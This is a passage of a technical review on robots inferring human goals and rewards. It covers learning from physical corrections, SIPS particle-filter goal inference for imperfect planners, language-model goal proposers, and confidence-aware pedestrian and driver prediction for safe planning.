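A better update rule cannot recover information that the push never contained, but the person can supply some of it in words. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines pushes with short spoken or written comments. In one manipulation task, the error in the reward weights was 0.044, compared with 0.102 for pushes alone. An update based on language alone did equally well, at 0.043, but the language model had received a description of the push in its prompt. The comments mainly helped identify which of several coupled features the person cared about.

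The timing of a push is also informative. Under the fixed-rate rule, the weights don't change when the person doesn't push, because the intended path is then the same as the planned one. Under a full Bayesian model, not pushing would count as evidence that the plan was acceptable. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a model to predict when people would step in for each possible goal, and used it with Bayes' rule to infer the goal. Adding the time of the correction to its position and initial direction improved early estimates of the goal. Timing helped little when the robot already had the end point of the correction and needed to learn finer constraints.

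*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the moments before a person corrects a robot to learn a value function. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people to a robot arm picking up and placing objects. The assumption that worked best was also the simplest, that the value of the robot's behaviour falls at each step until the person intervenes. Comparisons based on this assumption were the most useful for predicting when a correction would come, while comparisons between the corrected and planned paths were especially good for inferring the goal. A model that combined the two did well on both tasks, including for people not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to change a robot's behaviour during a task.

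Some preferences remain ambiguous no matter how the person moves the arm. If a cup stands beside a laptop, pulling the arm away from one also pulls it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person move the laptop instead. The system replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person edits a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Path length, posture and distance from the cup all stay the same, so the edit can only reflect a preference about the laptop.

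FERRET learns the features themselves rather than the weights on them. One version scores the position of the gripper relative to each object, so moving the laptop to the left is equivalent to moving the gripper to the right. When they learned from movements of the arm in the scene with the cup and the laptop, all versions heavily penalized the area around both objects, so none learned the correct feature. When they learned from edits to the scene, the version that scores relative positions came close to the true feature. Two versions based on graph neural networks penalized too wide an area, but they were better at learning that the arm should avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup.

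This kind of teaching happens outside the task, so it would complement an online rule by supplying features whose weights the robot could then learn from pushes. Ngui and colleagues generated all the example edits themselves. They plan a user study on when people would choose to correct the scene instead of the arm.

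## Inferring goals from people who plan imperfectly

A person who pushes a robot arm too hard makes a mistake in the action itself. People also make planning mistakes, where they do exactly what they intended but the plan was bad. For example, someone may walk to a locked door and only then remember that the key is upstairs. The Boltzmann-rational model cannot represent planning mistakes, because it assumes that the person knows the true value of every action and sometimes picks a worse one by chance.

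*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models someone who plans a short way ahead, acts on the plan and then plans again. Its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), infers the person's goal and plan together and updates both after every action. θ is again one goal from a short list.

### What action noise leaves out

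*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one in a maze where both are easy to find. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer but takes more searching to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour in both mazes because the true values are the same. An observer using it would have to attribute the difference to chance or a change of preference.

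Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study such mistakes in a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems. An agent walks through a maze to reach one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so an agent that opens the wrong door may never reach its gem.

Suppose the agent opens one door, notices a second door behind it and goes back for another key. A Boltzmann observer treats each step back as a separate random error by someone who still wants the gem that seemed likely before, so its belief changes slowly. If the agent has instead wasted its only key and can no longer reach any gem, every action is worth zero under every goal, so all actions are equally probable and the belief stops changing. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, it stopped with the wrong gem rated most likely.

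Discounting causes a further error. Take a gem worth 1, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 5, and a choice between a step towards the gem and a step away. The Boltzmann model gives the step towards it a probability of 0.68 if the gem is 3 steps away, but only 0.53 if it is 20 steps away. If there is one gem at each distance, a step towards both therefore multiplies the odds for the nearer one by 1.28, even though the person would have to take that step to reach either gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw this effect in the first moves of one trajectory, where the Boltzmann observer came to favour the red gem without good reason.

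### A person with a planning budget

In the SIPS model, the person looks for a plan using a noisy version of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores promising states first. It scores each state s by f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of reaching s and h(s) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. In the maze, h is usually the grid distance to the goal, ignoring walls and doors. The search picks the next state to explore with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/ν), where ν sets the noise.

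The search ends when it has used up a random budget of states. In the main experiments, this budget is the number of successes before the second failure in a series of trials that each succeed with probability 0.95, which averages 38 states. The person then follows the path to the last state the search selected. They plan again only when they reach the end of this path or something unexpected happens.

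The randomness is now in the planning, and the person carries out each plan exactly. Turning back requires only one new plan instead of a run of unlikely steps. Wasting a key is also easy to explain, because a short search with a distance estimate that ignores doors tends to lead straight towards the gem.

### Particles that hold plans

Computing the exact belief would require a sum over every plan the person might have made at every moment. SIPS uses a particle filter instead. Each particle holds a goal, a plan and the path that the plan has predicted so far. The algorithm has four steps:

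1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior and start with an empty plan.
2. At each new observation, advance every particle by one action of its plan. If the plan has run out or does not cover the particle's current state, run the planner with a new random budget and add the result.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state, given the state that the particle predicts.
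4. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, resample them and then "rejuvenate" the new set before the next observation.

Step 3 allows for a little noise in what the observer sees. The noise in positions has a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a particle that is one square off has its weight divided by e⁸, or about 3,000. Observations of facts such as whether a door is locked have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

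The test in step 4 uses the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where the weights w sum to one. This equals the number of particles if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. When it falls below a set fraction of the number of particles (a quarter in the main experiments), SIPS draws a new set of particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

Rejuvenation restores variety by proposing one of two changes to each particle. The first replaces its goal, favouring goals close to the person's current position, and simulates a complete new history for that goal, so a goal that disappeared in resampling can return. The second keeps the goal but replans from roughly the moment when the predicted path departed from the observed one. A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects the change based on how well the new and old histories explain the observations,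 with a correction for how likely the algorithm is to propose each.

A simplified version of one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples illustrates the steps. The red gem needs no key, the yellow gem is behind one door, and the blue gem is behind that door and a second door. The example uses three particles, one for each gem, and the threshold for resampling is half the number of particles. The weights are rounded.

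| Event | What the particles predicted | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes the first key | Red: walk to the gem. Yellow and blue: take the key | Red 0, yellow 0.5, blue 0.5 |
| The person passes the second key | Yellow: go to the first door. Blue: take the second key | Red 0, yellow 1, blue 0 |
| SIPS resamples and rejuvenates | | Yellow 0.33, yellow 0.33, new blue 0.33 |
| The person opens the first door | All: open the door | No change |
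| The person turns back | Yellow: walk on to the gem. New blue: fetch the second key | Yellow 0, yellow 0, new blue 1 |

The first blue particle failed because its plan was better than the person's. It would have collected both keys before opening any door. The new blue particle has a shorter plan that ends at the first door, so it fits everything the person has done. When that plan runs out, a new search finds the second door and that it needs another key. The yellow particles still have steps left in their plans, so they need no new planning.

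The effective sample size measures only how unevenly the weight is spread. If all the particles are equally wrong, their weights stay equal after rescaling, so SIPS neither resamples nor rejuvenates. Using more particles with varied plans makes it less likely that all of them are equally wrong.

### Planning only as far as the person does

A Boltzmann observer has to solve the whole task for every goal. The maze has about 100,000 states, and the largest of the four test problems has about 10³⁰. SIPS models the person as not having solved the whole task, so a particle's plan has to reach only as far as the person is assumed to have planned. In most steps, only a few particles need to extend their plans.

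Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this on the gem puzzle and three other problems. In taxi, a driver carries a passenger across a grid. In block words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In intrusion detection, a hacker carries out one of 20 sets of attacks on computer servers. They compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computed a Boltzmann policy for each goal in advance. Each pair of accuracy figures below gives the share of trajectories in which the true goal ranked first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the trajectory.

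| Problem | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.86 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.80 | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.73, 0.96 | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 late, 0.94 early | 28.0 | 1,069 |

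The times include planning done in advance, averaged over the trajectory. They come from different computers and programming languages, but the number of states visited shows a similar gap, with about 2,100 for SIPS in the gem puzzle compared with 250,000.

With three gems, an accuracy of 0.33 is no better than guessing. The comparison method's planner had not converged after 250,000 updates, so its values were useless. This is good evidence against planning everything in advance, but weak evidence about which observation model is better. The oracle helps separate the two questions because it uses the same Boltzmann model but plans only for the states in the test trajectories, which it sees beforehand. No real observer could do this. SIPS was more accurate than the oracle early on in three of the four problems, but less accurate later in all four.

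The test also favoured SIPS, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect trajectories with the same agent model and settings that SIPS assumed. They turned rejuvenation off because it is hard to tune and can slow the algorithm down. Most of the problems do not allow irreversible failure, so the accuracy figures hardly measure SIPS's main advantage, which is its ability to cope with such failure.

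A third method, plan recognition as planning, was often more accurate than SIPS. It scores each goal by how much longer the person's route has become than the shortest one, much as Dragan and Srinivasa score an unfinished reach. A quarter of the way through the imperfect block-words trajectories, it ranked the true goal first every time, compared with 80 per cent of the time for SIPS. But it has to find a new best plan for every goal at every step, which took 39 seconds per step, compared with 4.4 for SIPS. It also assumes that the person can still reach the goal. In one example, the agent wasted its key on the way to the blue gem, and the method switched to the yellow gem because only that gem was still within reach.

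### Comparison with human observers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to watch ten trajectories in the gem puzzle, six of them with clear mistakes or failures, and to judge the agent's goal every six steps. SIPS's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the oracle. On the trajectory with the forgotten second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. These experiments did use rejuvenation. But the sample was tiny, with eight participants according to the paper's main text and five according to its supplement.

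The agreement also concerns how people interpret behaviour, which may differ from how they behave. A separate test used trajectories from five people who solved the puzzles themselves, 30 each. After three quarters of a trajectory, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in block words. For simulated agents that matched its assumptions, the figures were 73 and 87 per cent. According to the supplement, each person's actions were recorded once they had achieved the goal, so these data may contain no failed attempts.

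SIPS was fairly robust to other mismatches. With simulated Boltzmann agents, it was right 58 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle and 82 per cent in block words. Accuracy in the gem puzzle rose to 90 per cent when the agents used a better distance estimate than SIPS assumed, because they made fewer mistakes. Accuracy in block words fell to 43 per cent when the agents used a very poor estimate. It was no better, at 37 per cent, when SIPS assumed the same poor estimate, because behaviour that random contains little evidence about the goal.

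### Inferring how much a person thinks

SIPS draws each budget from a distribution that its designers set in advance. Jacob and colleagues estimate the distribution for each agent, together with the reward, from a collection of its trajectories. The probability of an action is then an average over possible budgets:

P(a | s, θ) = Σ P(budget) × P(a | s, θ, budget)

Computing this sum normally requires planning once for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planners that improve their answer step by step, so a search 20 moves deep also produces the answers for every shallower search.

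The researchers tested the model on simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. It predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next actions exactly, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the search depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model gave about the same β for all five agents. The agents followed the researchers' own model, so the test mainly shows that the method can recover a search budget when there is one. An observer could fit such a model beforehand and then use it in an online filter.

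People can also plan badly because they overlook part of the situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models a driver who notices only some of the objects in a scene and plans as if the others were absent. The method recovered the strength of three attention biases from 80 simulated trajectories per driver. The scenes came from real traffic recordings, but the drivers' biases were simulated. The model also assumes that the driver's attention is fixed at the start, so it cannot represent someone who notices a cyclist halfway through a turn.

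### Goals that are not on the list

Rejuvenation can restore a goal that SIPS has dropped, but only if the goal was on the original list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by proposing new goals based on the person's actions. The paper uses a harder version of block words in which the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters. The 9 to 11 blocks in each puzzle can spell between 145 and 807 words, and an exact filter would have to plan for all of them.

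Open-ended SIPS keeps only N words at a time. After every action, it looks at the letters already stacked and uses a simple statistical model of spelling to suggest N words that would complete them. For each suggestion, it simulates how someone with that goal would have planned from the start, and sets the weight to

P(θ) × P(actions so far | θ) / Q(θ)

where Q(θ) is the probability of suggesting θ. Dividing by Q(θ) prevents the filter from treating a suggestion as evidence. If the spelling model suggests one word ten times as often as another, each of its suggestions counts a tenth as much. (The teleoperation filter of Fu and colleagues makes no such correction.) The filter then updates the words it already held, resamples the combined set down to N and merges duplicates.

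Suppose someone has stacked "i" on "n" and "k", and the spelling model suggests "pink". The person then puts "t" on top of "p". The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but someone spelling it would have moved "p" onto "i", and would now have to take "t" off first. The weight of "pink" therefore falls sharply, and resampling will probably remove it.

The observation model differs from the one in the 2020 algorithm. The person again chooses actions with Boltzmann noise, but the values come from a limited search, so the person can make mistakes in both planning and acting.

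A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 puzzles and typed their guesses as the stack grew. The researchers compared the guesses with each method's probabilities, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. Open-ended SIPS with only two particles matched people's guesses best, scoring 0.35. Exact inference scored 0.31, and suggestions without filtering scored about 0.30. Guesses from one half of the participants scored only 0.44 against guesses from the other half, which left little room for a better score. The researchers had tuned the models to maximise this measure.

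The filter was much faster than exact inference as well. The results below use the faster of two search methods.

| Method | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only, 2 samples | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.0004 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 20 particles | 0.173 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
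| Exact inference over all words | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |

The approximation beats exact inference when the score is the probability given to the true word. A filter can score higher by concentrating on a few plausible words, while the exact belief is spread over hundreds. Two particles are enough for a good average score, but single runs vary so much that an assistant would do better with 20.

The filter still depends on its source of suggestions. In one puzzle the word was "chump", and the researchers chose the moves to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step, and the filter with two particles did not find it any earlier. Exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two moves before that. The spelling model is also useful only when the goals are words. For other tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using language models as a source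 of knowledge about which subgoals tend to go together.

### Language models as proposers and judges

Several later systems use language models to propose goals directly, and most also replace the planner with the language model. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to propose a few hypotheses, remove the unlikely ones and estimate the probabilities for Bayes' rule. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) does this one action at a time. Its language model lists what someone with each goal might do next and how likely each option is, and the system updates its belief about the person's goal once they act.

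*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces thought-tracing, the method closest to SIPS. Thought-tracing keeps four written hypotheses about what a person thinks or wants. After each action, a language model revises them and rates how likely the action was under each, on a six-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The algorithm resamples the hypotheses when the effective sample size is low and rewords them when they become too similar.

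These steps resemble those of a particle filter, but rewording a hypothesis does not bring back a goal that the filter has dropped. The language model is also given the latest action when it revises the hypotheses, and it then scores them on the same action. Without a correction such as dividing by Q(θ), the filter partly counts that action twice. Kim and colleagues leave out the full weights because most commercial language models do not provide the necessary probabilities.

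Thought-tracing alone lowered the accuracy of all four language models tested on questions about a person's goal in one household benchmark. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 39.8 to 37.8 per cent. When the models also reasoned step by step before answering, thought-tracing helped two of them and hurt the other two. It was more useful for questions about what the person believed, where combining it with step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74.5 to 93.1 per cent. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

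*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how goal recognition can fail without a planner. After seeing someone move a block labelled P, a language model narrowed 21 possible goals to the 8 in which P seemed important. The true goal was not among those 8, because P had little to do with it. People often move a block only to get at the one underneath, and a planner would discover this by working out the steps towards each goal.

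When a person's actions give only weak evidence of their goal, a system can also ask them. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) infers goals from conversation alone. It has a language model play a person with each goal and checks how likely that person would be to say what the user said. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the method to sets of goals that change. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines conversation with actions in BALI, a system that helps a person cook. A language model proposes dishes, scores them against what the person has said and done, and drops those that no longer fit.

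In BALI, the robot asks a question when the entropy of its belief about the person's goal, divided by the highest possible entropy for that number of goals, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty jumps after each question and then declines, so the robot doesn't keep asking. The robot picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI without questions ranked the right dish first at 57.5 per cent of steps, hardly more than the 56.7 per cent for the 2024 conversation method. But it chose better actions, with 4.9 unnecessary steps per session instead of 13.4. With about two questions per session and a larger language model, accuracy rose to 78.9 per cent and unnecessary steps fell to 3.1, so most of the gain in identifying the dish came from asking questions.

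The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds, and Ghose and colleagues leave imperfect behaviour to future work. They also ran three trials with real people, and each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. That delay may be acceptable when a person and a robot take turns in a kitchen, but it is far too long for steering or driving. *MindZero* (2026) aims to avoid it by training a model to output likely goals and their probabilities from images and text. The model does not simulate a plan for each goal or apply Bayes' rule while the person acts.

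## Predicting pedestrians when the model of the person may be wrong

When a person's actions fit none of the candidate rewards, a filter can still assign a probability close to 1 to one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce such errors with a more detailed model of how people plan. A robot that only has to keep out of a pedestrian's way can instead use a simple model of the person, which takes less computation, and estimate at each step how reliable that model is.

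### Certainty without a good explanation

Suppose a person crosses a room in one-metre steps north, east, south or west. The robot's model contains two distant goals, A to the north and B to the north-west. The value of a step is how much it shortens the remaining walk, in metres. A step north is worth 1 if the goal is A and 0.71 if it is B, while a step east is worth 0 for A and −0.71 for B. The robot uses a fixed β of 5 and initially treats the two goals as equally likely.

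The person is going to A, but there is spilled coffee on the direct path that the robot doesn't know about. The person steps east to get round it. This step has a probability of 0.0066 under A and 0.0004 under B. It is very unlikely under both hypotheses, but 16 times as likely under A, so the belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.94. A second step east raises it to 0.996. The filter now gives a 98 per cent chance that the next step will be north and a 0.7 per cent chance that it will be east again.

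In this case the filter infers the right goal, but its forecast is wrong. If the person were instead walking to a third place, to the east and missing from the list, the numbers would be the same and the inferred goal would be wrong too. Both likelihoods are tiny, which indicates that something is wrong, but rescaling the belief discards that information.

### Inferring β along with the goal

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep this information by treating β as a second hidden quantity. They interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model, whatever the person's actual level of rationality. The belief now covers every pair of θ and β, and the update has the usual form:

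bₜ₊₁(θ, β) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ, β) bₜ(θ, β)

A high β puts almost all the probability on the best steps towards each goal, so belief in that value rises when the person takes one of those steps and falls sharply when they don't. Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. The Q-values don't depend on β, so using several values requires no extra planning.

With two goals and two values of β, the grid has four cells. The table gives the update for one step east.

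| Goal | β | Probability of a step east | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| B | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.25 | 0.577 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.406 |

The belief in the lower β is now 0.98. The belief in A is only 0.59, because the steps of someone who walks almost at random reveal little about where they are going. Averaged over the four cells, the chance that the next step is east again is 20 per cent. With β fixed at 5, it would be 0.6 per cent.

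The forecast also narrows, as it should, when the person keeps walking in one direction. After five steps north, the chance of a step east falls to 0.9 per cent. It then rises to 7 per cent after one sidestep and 21 per cent after two.

A full grid is practical only when θ has a few possible values. For a continuous parameter, Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a single running estimate of θ and a belief over β alone. They treat the person's walking speed this way.

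### From the forecast to a safety margin

To forecast several steps ahead, the robot calculates the probability of each position the person could move to next, then repeats the calculation from each of those positions. This produces a map of where the person may be at each future moment. Fisac and colleagues use a small quadcopter whose planner rejects any point on a path if the chance of the person being dangerously close at that moment exceeds 1 per cent.

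"Dangerously close" means inside a square 0.3 metres wide, enlarged by the furthest that wind and the quadcopter's own dynamics could carry it from its planned path. A method called FaSTrack computes that distance in advance, and it stays fixed during the flight. The forecast does change. When β falls, the forecast spreads to the sides, and more of the room exceeds the 1 per cent limit. In the example, inferring β would keep the robot out of the space east of the person, where a robot with β fixed at 5 could fly.

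The limit applies to each moment separately. Fisac and colleagues use the risk at the riskiest moment as an estimate of the risk of the whole path. They acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

### Tests with recorded walks

Sixteen people each walked three courses while a motion-capture system recorded them. The researchers then replayed the 48 walks while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space, so the walkers could not react to it. The quadcopter's planned speed was at most 0.25 metres per second in each direction, about a quarter of walking speed, so it had to start avoiding people early. The quadcopter either inferred β or used a fixed value of 0.05 or 10.

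On the first course, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, and all three versions did about equally well. The second course had a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to the person. On the third course, people walked to two known goals and then to one that the robot did not know. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

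The robot with very low confidence came closer to people, possibly because someone who chose every step at random would not get far, so the forecast stays centred on where the person already is. The two fixed values are extremes, and the study does not show how well an intermediate value would have done. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person, but only as a demonstration, without measurements.

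A falling β can also make up for deliberate simplifications in the model. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, forecast each person's path separately and ignore how people react to one another. If one person swerves to avoid another, the swerve looks irrational under the model, so they expect β to fall and the forecast for that person to widen. They flew two quadcopters around two people, and each quadcopter replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds.

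### What a low β leaves open

A low β means the model predicts badly, but it doesn't show why. The person may be wandering about on the phone or avoiding something missing from the model, or they may have changed their mind. The robot should give them more room in any case, so the cause hardly matters for the next second or two.

How the robot should learn what the person wants depends on the cause. If the steps are noisy, the robot should keep collecting evidence about the same goal. If a feature is missing, more evidence won't help until someone adds the feature. If the person has changed their mind, the old evidence is misleading. In the example, one step east has the same likelihood in all three cases, but later steps may distinguish them. A person with a new goal from the robot's list soon looks rational again, while a person avoiding a spill looks irrational only near the spill.

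### Pushes that no available weight explains

The rule for learning from physical corrections changes the available weights even when the person pushed the arm for a reason those weights don't represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to prevent this.

Joint inference over continuous weights and β is too slow during a movement, so they estimate β first, from how efficient the push was. For a push u, the robot finds the weakest push u\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and computes

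β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. Take an arm with seven joints, λ = 1, and a weakest push of strength 1. A push of strength 1.1 gives β̂ = 7/0.42, or about 17. If the person pushed mostly sideways with a strength of 3, β̂ is 7/16, or about 0.4. Most of that effort did nothing to the known features, so it was probably about something else.

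To learn which values of β̂ are suspicious, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each make single corrections to a seven-joint arm. They knew what each person was trying to correct, and could add that feature to the robot's set or remove it. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. These data give a probability that the known features explain a new push, which scales the update:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α w (Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

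The factor w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the update is the same as the earlier rule, and at w = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. Because w also depends on the new weights, the robot solves the equation numerically.

Another 12 people then compared this rule with the earlier one on four tasks. The arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and for each error the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When the feature was missing, the new rule had significantly lower regret and its estimated weights fluctuated less. When the robot had the feature, the two rules did not differ significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule, but not that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. This is to be expected, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

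The signal fails when a known feature changes along with the missing one. In a separate study of complete demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their body, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, some of these paths also stayed far from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. More features make this worse, since some combination of weights will fit almost any single push. The researchers add that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a person whose choices don't follow the Boltzmann model, and they leave changes of mind to later work.

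### When the reward itself changes

Fisac and colleagues do not treat β as constant. In the example, after 20 steps north a filter with a constant β would need six sidesteps before it favoured the lower value. They therefore move the belief slightly back towards uniform between observations. A reward parameter that can change needs the same kind of prediction step:

b⁻(θ′) = Σ P(θ′ | θ) b(θ), with the sum over all θ

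Here b is the belief after the latest action, and b⁻ is the belief just before the next action updates it. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the simplest version, in which the person keeps the same goal with probability κ and is otherwise equally likely to switch to any of the others.

κ determines how much old evidence counts. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and each action is three times as likely under the goal it fits as under the other. The person takes ten actions that fit A and then begins to take actions that fit B.

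| κ | Belief in A after ten actions | After one action that fits B | Actions needed to favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99998 | 0.99995 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.809 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.482 | 1 |

At κ = 0.80 the filter follows a real change at once, but it also switches away from A when someone who still wants A makes a single slip. Its belief never reaches 0.9 however long the person keeps going, so a robot that waited for that level of confidence would never act. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) suggests discarding old evidence more abruptly, by basing a belief over five values of β on only the last two time steps. Designers can also use data to estimate how people switch intentions. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) fits recorded demonstrations with a model in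 which each hidden intention has its own reward.

A single rate of forgetting fits poorly when some parts of the hidden state change faster than others. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies a driver who repeatedly meets the same autonomous car as it tries to merge. The driver slowly forms an opinion of the car, represented by a number φ between 0 (assertive) and 1 (defensive). The driver's reward weights z, which trade progress against safety, change much faster. A driver who thinks the car will always give way puts more weight on progress.

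BAIT tracks φ and z with a two-layer particle filter, in which each of 20 particles for φ carries its own 50 particles for z. Each layer has its own prediction step. In most steps φ drifts a little, with a standard deviation of 0.07 when it is at 0.5, but with probability 0.02 it jumps to a random value so that the filter can recover from a wrong estimate. The weights z move halfway towards the values that φ implies, with some noise added.

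The evidence also fades at different rates. The filter scores z on the last five actions, weighting each 0.7 times as much as the one after it, so together they count as about 2.8 actions at full weight. Older actions influence z mainly through φ, which changes slowly and also depends on the distance between the cars and how fast they are closing.

In simulation, the filter was tested on drivers who could turn aggressive more suddenly than its model allowed. The mean squared error in φ was about 0.05, or a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a study with 30 people, the errors were similar or smaller. But because nobody can observe a real driver's φ, Mun and colleagues compared the filter's estimates with values they had fitted afterwards using much the same model, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

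The car uses the estimates to stop drivers from taking advantage of it. When too few merges succeed, or the driver seems to expect the car to yield, the car becomes less predictable. This held back the human drivers about as well as constant unpredictability did. Median trust was 3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 for a car that was always unpredictable and 5 for one that was always transparent. The controller took about 0.11 seconds per step and also ran on a real vehicle.

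### Planning safely under the joint belief

A forecast based on a belief can leave out what the person then does. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) gives up some precision to reduce this risk. It treats every action whose probability exceeds a threshold as possible, however much those probabilities differ. If each of three steps east has a probability of 20 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.8 per cent, so a forecast that drops sequences below 1 per cent would leave them out. The worst-case forecast includes them if its threshold is below 20 per cent, because it applies the threshold to each step separately. It still relies on the model's probabilities, though. With β fixed at 5, the threshold would have to be below 0.7 per cent to keep even one step east.

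*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) makes safety independent of the autonomous car's belief about the other driver. The car has a shield, a fallback controller that overrides the planner whenever some possible action by the other driver could take the cars out of a safe set. As long as the other driver steers and accelerates within the assumed limits, a wrong belief makes the drive slower and less comfortable but doesn't cause a crash. However, overrides are abrupt, and a planner that doesn't account for them will keep triggering them.

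SHARP therefore includes future overrides in its plans. It maintains a belief over β and the driver's preference between two lanes, using an update step and a prediction step. The planner builds a tree of up to 70 future situations and updates the belief on each branch as if the driver had just taken that branch's action. This lets the plan account for what the car will learn along the way, which the QMDP shortcut cannot do.

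Hu and colleagues simulated 50 overtaking manoeuvres and 50 junction crossings, using drivers' trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. SHARP's average cost was at least 16 per cent lower than that of a planner that penalised closeness to the other car and used the same shield and belief. Planning took 60 milliseconds on average. The recorded drivers could not respond to the simulated car, which matches the assumption in SHARP's model that other drivers don't respond. In 50 further runs with simulated drivers who did respond, SHARP still did better than the other planner.

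By 2026, computing the forecast was no longer the main obstacle for small groups. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) draws 8,192 pairs of β and goal from the joint belief and simulates a walk for each pair in parallel on a graphics processor. A ten-step forecast for one person takes 8 milliseconds, which is 300 times faster than ordinary Python code for the same method but only about 29 times faster than compiled code on a conventional processor.

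Their robot moved among five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, with 21 possible goals and 11 forecasts per second. At first it was too cautious, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movements for anyone who was standing still. They also reset the belief whenever a person left a goal, which discards all the earlier evidence when the person almost certainly has a new goal.

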